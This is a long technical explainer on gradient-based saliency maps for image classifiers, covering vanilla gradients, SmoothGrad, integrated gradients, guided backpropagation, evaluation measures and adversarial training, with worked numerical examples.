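# Saliency maps from ordinary and adversarially robust models: does robustness make them more interpretable?

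## What is a gradient saliency map, and what could make one good?

A saliency map is a picture that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a model's output, usually with brighter pixels for higher scores. People who build or audit image classifiers use these maps to learn what an answer depended on, such as whether a network that labels a photograph "boat" responded to the hull or to a caption in the corner. The simplest kind uses derivatives to measure how fast the output would change with a slight change to each individual pixel. Many of the more elaborate kinds modify this method.

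### From a classifier to its gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one score per class, called a logit. A colour image has three values per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue, so a 32-by-32-pixel photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, has 3,072 values. The class with the highest logit is the model's prediction, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Each layer of the network takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. In most of the networks relevant here, that function is the ReLU, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

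The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one logit with respect to the input values. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes it by working backwards from the logit and multiplying derivatives layer by layer. A ReLU passes the gradient back unchanged if its input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all pixels, so a map takes very little computation.

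*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies using the gradient to measure pixel importance by starting with a linear model. If a class score is S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written as a vector, then the size of each weight in w measures how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. The paper uses the logit rather than the softmax probability because a change to the image can raise the probability of "boat" just by lowering the score of another class.

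The idea is a little older than its use on deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined an "explanation vector" as the local gradient of a classifier's class probability, and tried it on iris flowers, handwritten digits and molecules. For the molecules, they examined the model's gradient for epoxides, a chemical group that tends to make compounds mutagenic. The gradient was positive in almost all the epoxide-containing compounds that were not steroids, but just below zero in almost all the steroids, which matches steroids' known immunity to this effect. Simonyan and colleagues then computed gradients for a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They expected the high-gradient pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by turning the maps into bounding boxes for a localisation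 contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method, unlike theirs, was trained on location labels. The gradients of an ordinary network therefore carry some information about where the object is, although the definition of a gradient map does not guarantee this.

### From the gradient to a picture

How the 3,072 signed derivatives are turned into a picture affects what the picture shows. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the logit, and a negative one means that darkening it does. Most maps keep only the absolute value. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggested that this is because a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, even though both are balls. The sign is meaningful on MNIST, where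 the handwritten digits are always white. *A matter of attitude* (2023) argues that absolute values discard useful information and proposes a separate map for each sign.

The derivatives for a pixel's three colour channels must also be combined into one value. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three magnitudes, but adding the magnitudes also works. Adding the signed values can hide sensitivity, since derivatives of +3 for red, 0 for green and −3 for blue would cancel and leave a sensitive pixel black.

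The gradient values are then scaled for display. A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest, so if the largest value is shown as white, nearly everything else looks black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) clips colour-image gradients at three standard deviations from their mean and rescales the result to the range from 0 to 1. Scaling each map separately discards the overall size of the gradient. Side-by-side maps from two models will therefore look identical if their gradients have the same pattern, even if one model's gradients are a thousand times larger.

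Some methods also multiply the gradient by the image. Smilkov and colleagues point out that this can make the image's own edges appear in the map, and that if black has the value 0, a black ball can never be highlighted, however much the prediction depends on it.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a model with a single input x that computes f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show what a gradient can miss. Below x = 1 the function equals x, so its slope is 1. Above x = 1 the ReLU outputs zero, so the function stays at 1 and its slope is 0. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x accounts for the whole rise because it is the only input. Yet the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so a saliency map at that point would be black.

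The derivative is correctly zero at x = 2, because a tiny change there has no effect. It measures sensitivity, or how much a small change in the input would change the output. Contribution is how much of the output is due to the input having its actual value rather than some other value, called the baseline, so it depends on the baseline chosen. Measured from x = 1.5, the contribution of x is zero, because f(1.5) is also 1. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline. They also propose an axiom that if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient violates this axiom, but their own method, integrated gradients, satisfies it. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along the straight line from baseline to input.

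Attribution methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because the smaller value determines the minimum. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, attributes half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

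Flat spots also occur in less artificial models. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters of points in a row, where the middle cluster belongs to one class, the outer two belong to another, and only horizontal position matters. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient, and therefore the explanation vector, is zero where the classifier is most certain. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) avoided small changes altogether by covering portions of the image and recording what happened to the output. That measures the effect of a large change, and the result depends on what replaces the covered part.

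The gradient is an exact description of how the model's output responds to infinitesimal changes in the input, except at the kink of a ReLU, where no single slope exists and software picks one by convention. Baehrens and colleagues write that it "follows the given model precisely by definition". The dispute is over what else it shows. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at", which already goes beyond describing infinitesimal changes. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) states this further step as the assumption that pixels with larger gradient magnitudes are more relevant to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. This is an empirical claim that could hold for one network and fail for another.

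### Two routes to a cleaner map, and adversarial training

The vanilla (unmodified) gradient map of an ordinary network mostly looks like noise that tends to cluster roughly around the object. Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise accurately reflects the network's dependence on scattered pixels or whether the raw gradient is a poor proxy for importance.

One response is to change the method and keep the same network, as SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients do. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. The other response is to keep the plain gradient and train the model so that its gradients are cleaner. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that adding random noise to the training images had this effect. Maps made by different methods from one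 model can be compared on how well they describe that model, but plain gradient maps from two models can't be compared this way, because each gives the exact local slopes of its own model.

Adversarial training is the most studied way of changing the model, and its original purpose had nothing to do with saliency maps. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but in such a way that the classifier gets it wrong, often with high confidence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the defence as a problem with two nested parts:

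$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The loss L is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation within the permitted size ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the average loss over the data low under that attack.

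In practice, the inner maximum is approximated, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at or near the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It moves each pixel value a small step up or down according to the sign of its derivative, returns any value outside the permitted range to that range, and repeats. Training then updates the model's weights using the altered image. The attack therefore uses an input gradient closely related to the one in a saliency map, although no term in the training formula rewards readable gradients.

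The permitted size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Tsipras and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, using ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞ and ε = 0.314 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ limit lets all 3,072 values change at once by up to four of the 255 steps of brightness. The ℓ2 limit lets one value change by up to 80 steps if the others stay fixed, or all of them by about 1.4 steps each, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.

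Budgets vary a good deal between studies. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞ on the same dataset, more than six times the budget of Tsipras and colleagues, so the term "robust model" means little without the norm and ε. Their robust model was much more accurate than the ordinary one under a PGD attack (54.3% versus 4.8%) but less accurate on unaltered images (80.5% versus 90.9%).

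### Four qualities that can come apart

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments as showing that adversarial training makes gradient maps "sparse, perceptually aligned, and hence more interpretable". The "hence" is a large inference. Sparsity and alignment are visible in the map itself, but a map can have both without being faithful to the model or stable.

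**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a map reflects what the model uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires an explanation to identify all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. What counts as influence depends on the test. If it means the effect of an infinitesimal change, the vanilla gradient is faithful by definition. If it means the effect of replacing a pixel, measuring it requires replacing pixels and observing the output. The two tests can give different results. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, but replacing x with 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0.

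In replacement tests, the network's score may drop simply because the network was not trained on images with holes in them, a problem Sundararajan and colleagues noticed early. ROAD, the test that Bhusal and colleagues use, fills the gaps with noisy estimates instead of a fixed colour to reduce this effect. A poorly designed measure can also reward a map that contains no information. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) considers a measure that multiplies the image by the map and checks how much confidence the model loses. A map that assigns 1 to every pixel leaves the image unchanged, so it can get the best score.

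**Stability** is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, and there are two ways of measuring it. For input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues add random noise too weak to alter the prediction and compute the structural similarity of the maps before and after. Output-side stability compares the map's change with the change in the logits. Their measure is relative output stability, where lower is better:

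$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\,(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\varepsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

In this formula, φ is the map, z is the vector of logits, and x′ is any nearby input with the same predicted class. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. The denominator makes the measure depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 leaves its predictions and the relative change in the map the same, but ROS falls to as little as a hundredth of its value.

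**Sparsity** is the concentration of the total score on few pixels. The common measure is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, φ₍₁₎ to φ₍d₎, it is

$$G = 1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\phi_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

where ‖φ‖₁ is the sum of the scores. A map of four equal pixels has G = 0, and one with its whole score on a single pixel out of four has G = 0.75. With many pixels the maximum approaches 1.

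**Perceptual alignment** is how closely the gradients resemble the structures a person sees in the image, such as the edges of an object. Tsipras and colleagues judged it by eye. Others compute whether the map's brightest pixel falls inside a hand-drawn outline, or what share of the map's total score does. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns that these figures measure agreement with the outline and do not show whether the model's output depends on the outlined region. Its example is a set of brain scans in which the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour.

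A saliency map can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose that every boat photograph in a training set came from a harbour camera that prints the date in one corner, and that the trained network's "boat" logit depends only on that date stamp. A map that highlights only the stamp is faithful and sparse, though it looks nothing like a boat. A map that traces the hull is well aligned but unfaithful, and a score based on the boat's outline would prefer it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can be well localised but unfaithful, or faithful but badly localised when the model relies on context. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* that an unfaithful map can create the illusion that a model relies on the correct features when it relies on noise or something spurious.

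Another example is a classifier that separates day from night by average brightness. Every pixel has the same weight in its logit, so its gradient map is a uniform grey, with a Gini index of 0 and no visible object. This map is accurate, and any sparser map would misrepresent the model's sensitivity.

A saliency map can be faithful without being stable. For example, a ReLU network with two input pixels can compute the logit max(x₁, x₂) as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (0.50, 0.49) the gradient is (1, 0), but if the second pixel rises to 0.51, the gradient becomes (0, 1). The map shifts entirely from one pixel to the other while the logit changes by only 0.01, even though both maps give the local slopes exactly.

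The easiest way to make saliency maps stable is to ignore the model. A program that marks only the centre pixel of every image produces maps that never change and are as sparse as possible. One that outlines the object in each image with an edge detector, using no classifier, produces maps that also look good.

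## Why do the gradients of ordinary networks look like noise, and what does averaging do?

An accurate network can have derivatives that fluctuate sharply, because training penalises wrong answers but doesn't directly limit slopes. Take the function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), which never strays more than 0.1 from the straight line x. Its derivative is 1 + 5 cos(50x), which runs from −4 to 6 and back each time x grows by about 0.13. Differentiation multiplies the height of a ripple by its frequency, here 0.1 × 50, so a ripple too small to affect any prediction can still dominate the gradient. For this reason, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) describe the gradient as a high-pass filter in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*.

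Suppose a logit is the sum of f over all pixels, so that every pixel matters equally. Two neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.50 and 0.56 would have derivatives of about 6.0 and −3.8, so the gradient map of a gently shaded wall would look like noise.

The gradients of real networks fluctuate in a similar way. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image in a random direction, by so little that the first and last images look the same to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed by a sizeable fraction of the largest value in the whole gradient.

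### Where the fluctuations come from

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the border. Bhusal and colleagues showed that, for a one-layer model with a smooth activation, the change in a gradient map is at most proportional to the product of the activation's curvature, the squared length of the weight vector and the size of the input change. The curvature is infinite at the kink of a ReLU, so this bound doesn't limit how much the map can change there.

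Adding layers multiplies the number of patches. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with one input, 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights, and plotted the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. They proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every added layer. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, greatly slow this decay. These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

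In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested how the ReLU's kink affects gradient maps in trained networks. They replaced the ReLU with a rounded version of adjustable sharpness and trained otherwise identical networks, stopping them at similar accuracy. On all three datasets, sharper bends produced grainier gradient maps on average. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average spatial frequency of the plain gradient map was 0.390 (in the paper's units) with ReLUs and 0.202 with a strongly rounded version.

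Another source of noise is max-pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small window. On the backward pass, the position of that value receives the window's whole gradient and the others receive zero. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found checkerboard patterns after this step in ResNet50, a 50-layer network. The fine-grained content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained copy, while average-pooling produced much less of it. So part of the noise comes from the architecture rather than from what the network has learned. It still describes the slopes accurately, since a tiny change to a value that isn't the largest has no effect on the pooled output.

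Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, attribute the noise to the forward pass instead. They argue that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, and that the gradient flows back along the path of any feature that gets through the ReLUs. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 after replacing the top-left 10 × 10 pixels of every training image with random values. Accuracy hardly changed, yet the gradient maps still highlighted that corner. They concluded that saliency maps can be "untruthful".

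That goes too far. The corner is useless for the task, but the logit does respond to changes there, and the gradient gives the size of that response correctly. When they measured how much of the score fell on the corner, they used the same patch in every image, so training gave the network no reason to become insensitive to it. The experiment shows that a network can be sensitive to pixels that carry no information about the class. (Feature leakage, the highlighting of places where informative features occur only in other images, is a further possible cause of misplaced scores.)

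In a harder test of the plain gradient, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of pixels in CIFAR-10 images with a constant, then trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. If a map finds the important pixels, accuracy should fall quickly and the area under the accuracy curve should be small. The area was 0.5568 for plain gradient maps, 0.5562 for pixels picked at random and 0.5536 for SmoothGrad. The plain gradient did no better than chance, and averaging barely helped. But the new networks can learn from whatever pixels remain, so the test measures how much irreplaceable class information the removed pixels held. The original network may have used those pixels even if they held little of it.

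### What SmoothGrad computes

In symbols, SmoothGrad's average over n noisy copies of the image is

$$\hat{M}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_i),\qquad \epsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Each pixel value receives its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As n grows, the average approaches its expected value. Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be the smoothed function, the model's average output over all noisy copies of x. Moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, because the noise does not depend on x. The derivative of the average is therefore the average of the derivatives:

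$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[f(x+\epsilon)]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)]$$

So as the number of samples grows, SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of f_σ. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves this for a class of functions that includes ReLU networks. The kinks in these networks don't affect the result because a noisy copy of the input has zero probability of landing exactly on one.

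In the example, averaging multiplies the sine term by exp(−50²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1 this factor is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004, and the slope differs from 1 by less than 0.00002 everywhere. With σ = 0.01 the factor is 0.88 and the slope still ranges from −3.4 to 5.4. These figures assume infinitely many samples. With σ = 0.1 and only 50 samples, the average slope would typically differ from 1 by about 0.5.

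The identity requires signed gradients. Averaging their absolute values in the same example would give about 3.2 instead of 1, because the positive and negative slopes could no longer cancel.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that the SmoothGrad map can also be obtained without derivatives, by fitting a linear function to the model's outputs at many noisy copies of the image. As the number of copies grows, the function's weights converge to the SmoothGrad map. This procedure is a variant of LIME, which explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs near a given input. Agarwal and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how fast the map can change as the image changes. The bound is inversely proportional to σ, so more noise gives a stronger guarantee that the map is stable.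 The number of samples needed to estimate the map accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of pixels, but with the square of the model's largest gradient.

### Less noise, or a different function?

At x = 0.063 the slope of the example function is −4, and the smoothed slope is 1. If x rises by 0.01, f falls by 0.038. The true slope predicts a fall of 0.04, which is close, while the smoothed slope predicts a rise of 0.01. If x rises by 1, f rises by 1.03. The smoothed slope is now the close one, predicting a rise of 1, while the true slope predicts a fall of 4. Which slope is the better explanation therefore depends on the size of the change being explained.

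Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "boat" is probably asking about larger changes than an invisible one in a single pixel. That favours averaging, and Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the gradient's fluctuations may be "essentially meaningless". Muzellec and colleagues found some evidence for this when they removed the fine-grained part of the gradient and used the rest to predict the network's output after small changes to the image. The errors were close to those of the full gradient, and smaller than those of shuffled, random or all-zero gradients. The full gradient must be more accurate for small enough changes, so their result concerns changes of a finite size.

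However, people use the original model f, with its ripples. Adversarial attacks exploit the kind of steep local slopes that averaging removes, so a SmoothGrad map of an easily fooled network can look as clean as the plain gradient map of a network that is hard to fool. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues treat the smoothed function as a surrogate for the model and define an "explanation gap" as the squared distance between the gradients of the two functions, summed over the data. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

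They estimate the gap from the change in the map's average spatial frequency. For SmoothGrad on Imagenette, the estimated gap was 0.104 with the ReLU network but only 0.005 with the rounded one, whose gradients had little grain to remove. The estimate is crude because it is zero for any two equally grainy maps, even if they highlight different pixels.

The two readings coincide for a classifier that averages its outputs over noisy copies of the image, as some robust classifiers do, because the smoothed function is then the model. The question is still open for ordinary networks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, a 2025 paper, calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model.

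*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) describes SmoothGrad's result as approximately the plain gradient plus a series of terms containing higher derivatives and σ, and denies that the method smooths the gradient. For the example function, this series adds up to exactly the factor exp(−50²σ²/2), so the smoothing and series accounts agree. They differ for ReLU networks, whose higher derivatives are zero inside each linear patch and do not exist at the borders. The series therefore adds nothing to the plain gradient, but the average over noisy copies still differs from it.

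### Choosing the amount of smoothing

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that researchers should report them along with the map. For SmoothGrad, the main assumption is the noise level, σ. Smilkov and colleagues chose it by eye and recommended 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values, though they noted that the best level varies from image to image. They saw little improvement from averaging more than 50 samples.

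The choice of noise level σ can change the conclusion. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour studied a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, and proved that maps made with different σ can contradict each other. Differentiation amplifies high frequencies and averaging damps them, so the map mostly reflects a middle band of frequencies. Doubling σ halves the frequency at the centre of that band, so someone who tries several values and keeps the most convincing map is also choosing which frequencies it shows.

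Their remedy is to pick the σ whose band best matches the model's own spectrum, or to average over many values of σ. The first rule makes the choice less arbitrary, but it does not always produce maps that score better. In a deletion test on ImageNet, which removes pixels in order of their saliency and tracks the class probability, the rule scored 0.187, worse than the 0.157 for the usual fixed σ (lower is better).

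Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, object that the noise creates impossible images by pushing pixel values outside the valid range. With σ at 20% of the range, this happened to 12.62% of the noisy pixel values in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their method, AdaptGrad, gives each pixel its own σ, small enough to keep at least 95% of its noisy values within the range. A mid-grey pixel gets a σ of about 22% of the range, but a fully black or white one gets no noise. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on the picture's brightness, which has no obvious connection to how the model behaves.

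Muzellec and colleagues smooth the gradient itself by discarding spatial frequencies above a cut-off. For each network and method, they tune the cut-off to maximise the insertion score (the class probability as the top-scored pixels are added to a blank image) minus the deletion score. On ImageNet photographs not used for tuning, this raised the difference from 0.18 to 0.28 for a ResNet50's plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. A second faithfulness measure, which removes random sets of pixels and compares the drop in output with their scores, barely changed for the plain gradient, going from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the second measure's bias towards grainy maps, because they found that it gives higher scores to grainy maps even when the maps are random. The measure they tuned for may have the opposite bias, so the gain is weak evidence that the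 discarded detail was meaningless.

### Integrated gradients and the picture it inherits

SmoothGrad does little about flat spots. For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.1 almost never reaches the sloping part below 1, so the average slope stays at zero. Integrated gradients averages along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x instead, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

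$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′). Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the slope along a path gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

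They also argued that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives four other sets of axioms that do single out the method.

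Completeness fixes only the sum of the pixel scores, so the individual scores can still be very noisy. Integrated gradients maps were about as grainy as plain gradient maps (0.396 against 0.390) on the Imagenette ReLU network of Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues.

The multiplication changes the picture more than the averaging does. The day-or-night classifier's gradient map was a uniform grey. With a black baseline, its integrated gradients score for each pixel is that pixel's brightness divided by the number of pixels, so the map is a copy of the photograph. With a white baseline, a map of the absolute scores is the photographic negative. Both are correct as contributions relative to their baselines, and both satisfy completeness. But if the photograph shows a church, both maps show a crisp church, even though the classifier cannot recognise one.

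Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour compared integrated gradients with and without the multiplication on ImageNet. The multiplied maps looked better but did worse on the deletion test, scoring 0.204 against 0.182.

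## How does guided backpropagation make clean pictures, and what do they show?

Guided backpropagation makes crisp pictures by changing only how the backward pass handles each ReLU, without averaging gradients or multiplying them by the image. Because of this change, its result is no longer the gradient of the logit.

### The rule at a ReLU

Suppose a ReLU received the number y in the forward pass, and the signal R now reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation, R is the derivative of the logit with respect to the ReLU's output. The signal T that continues down to the next layer depends on the method:

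$$T=\begin{cases}\mathbb{1}[y>0]\;R & \text{vanilla gradient}\\ \mathbb{1}[R>0]\;R & \text{DeconvNet}\\ \mathbb{1}[y>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R>0]\;R & \text{guided backpropagation}\end{cases}$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Four cases cover all the possibilities:

| y (forward) | R (from above) | Vanilla gradient | DeconvNet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
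| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeconvNet, short for deconvolutional network, was introduced first, in the 2013 paper that also measured importance by covering parts of the image. It depends on max-pooling layers. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that Springenberg and colleagues had built a network without such layers, so in 2014 they devised guided backpropagation, which combines DeconvNet's mask with the ordinary gradient's. A negative R means that a higher output from this unit would lower the logit, so dropping negative values seems reasonable if the aim is to see only the evidence for a class.

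Grün and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave sharper pictures than the other methods of this type. They also applied it to four well-known networks with ImageNet error rates from 41.8% to 23.4%, and saw more sharply focused features in the more accurate ones. They took this as a good example of how such pictures help explain a network's performance, but the pictures can only do that if they show what the network does with the image.

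### A network with two pixels

Take a network with two input pixels, four hidden ReLU units and two classes. The units have weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the image x = (1, 1) each unit receives the value 1, so all four are active. The output weights are (1, 1, −2, −0.5) for class 1 and (1, 1, −0.5, −2) for class 2. The gradient of each logit adds up the units' weights, multiplied by the output weights:

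$$\nabla f_1 = (1-2,\;1-0.5)=(-1,\;0.5),\qquad \nabla f_2=(1-0.5,\;1-2)=(0.5,\;-1)$$

Brightening the first pixel therefore lowers the logit of class 1 and raises that of class 2, and brightening the second does the reverse. Guided backpropagation drops the negative output weights. The positive weights are the same for both classes, so the guided map is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) for both. DeconvNet gives the same map here because every unit is active. If the network also had a fifth unit with weights (−1, 0) and an output weight of 3, that unit would be inactive for this image. DeconvNet would still pass that unit's signal back and produce (−2, 1), while the gradient and the guided map would not change.

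The guided map can also give a positive score to a pixel that counts against a class. The first pixel raises the logit of class 1 through one unit and lowers it by twice as much through another. Its score is positive because guided backpropagation keeps the smaller effect and drops the larger one.

The map also depends on how the network is built. The first and third units always have the same value, so a single unit with output weight 1 − 2 = −1 for class 1 could replace them. Merging both pairs this way gives a network with the same logits and gradients for every image, but its guided map is (0, 0.5) for class 1 and (0.5, 0) for class 2.

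### Why random networks return the image

In the example, the guided map equals the image only by coincidence. The four-unit network gives (1, 1) for any image with two positive pixels. With many units whose weights point in all directions, however, the map does approach the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved this for an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. A convolutional layer applies each of its N small filters to every patch of the image. If y_j is the j-th patch, w_i the i-th filter and V_{ij,k} the weight from that filter at that patch to class k, the guided map is

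$$s_k(x)\;\propto\;\sum_j D_j^{\top}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,V_{ij,k})\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]\;w_i$$

where D_jᵀ puts the patch back in its place in the image. As N grows, the inner average approaches the product of two expected values. With Gaussian weights of standard deviation c, these are

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,V)]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[w\cdot y>0]\,w\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

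The second formula follows from geometry. A filter is active on a patch when its component along the patch is positive. Random filters have no preferred direction, so the active filters' components at right angles to the patch cancel, while their components along it add up. Their average therefore points in the direction of the patch, and putting all the patches back in place reproduces the picture. The result does not depend on the class k, because the positive parts of the output weights have the same average for every class.

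For the vanilla gradient, the first factor is the average of V itself, which is zero, so the contributions that would have formed the image cancel and leave random noise.

The proof assumes that all weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance, that there are many filters, and that all patches have the same length ‖y‖. It also ignores the image's borders. The equal-length assumption matters little for the argument. Patches of a real photograph differ in length, and the formula then returns each patch divided by its length, which makes dark regions relatively brighter but leaves the picture recognisable.

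The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patch. For 3-by-3 colour patches, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. In their tests, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels gave a readable guided map of a tabby cat, while a random network with 4,096 fully connected hidden units gave noise. Even when the image was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 such units did not match 64 convolutional filters. Each 7-by-7 filter only has to help recover the 147 values in a colour patch, whereas each fully connected unit has weights for the whole image.

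The same theory explains why DeconvNet relies on max-pooling. In the random network without pooling, DeconvNet produced noise because inactive filters contributed as much as active ones. Max-pooling usually picks an active unit, so the backward pass mostly skips the inactive ones and DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation. The two methods still differ somewhat, which may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures.

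### From random networks to trained ones

The theorem does not apply to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers only part of the image. Filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges activate few units and drop out of the map, and later layers remove more patches. They add that the guided signal looks nearly the same whichever unit of the first fully connected layer it starts from, so the choice of class hardly matters. Their evidence is that two of these units have similar histograms of weights. This is weak evidence, because two units with similar histograms can have their weights arranged quite differently.

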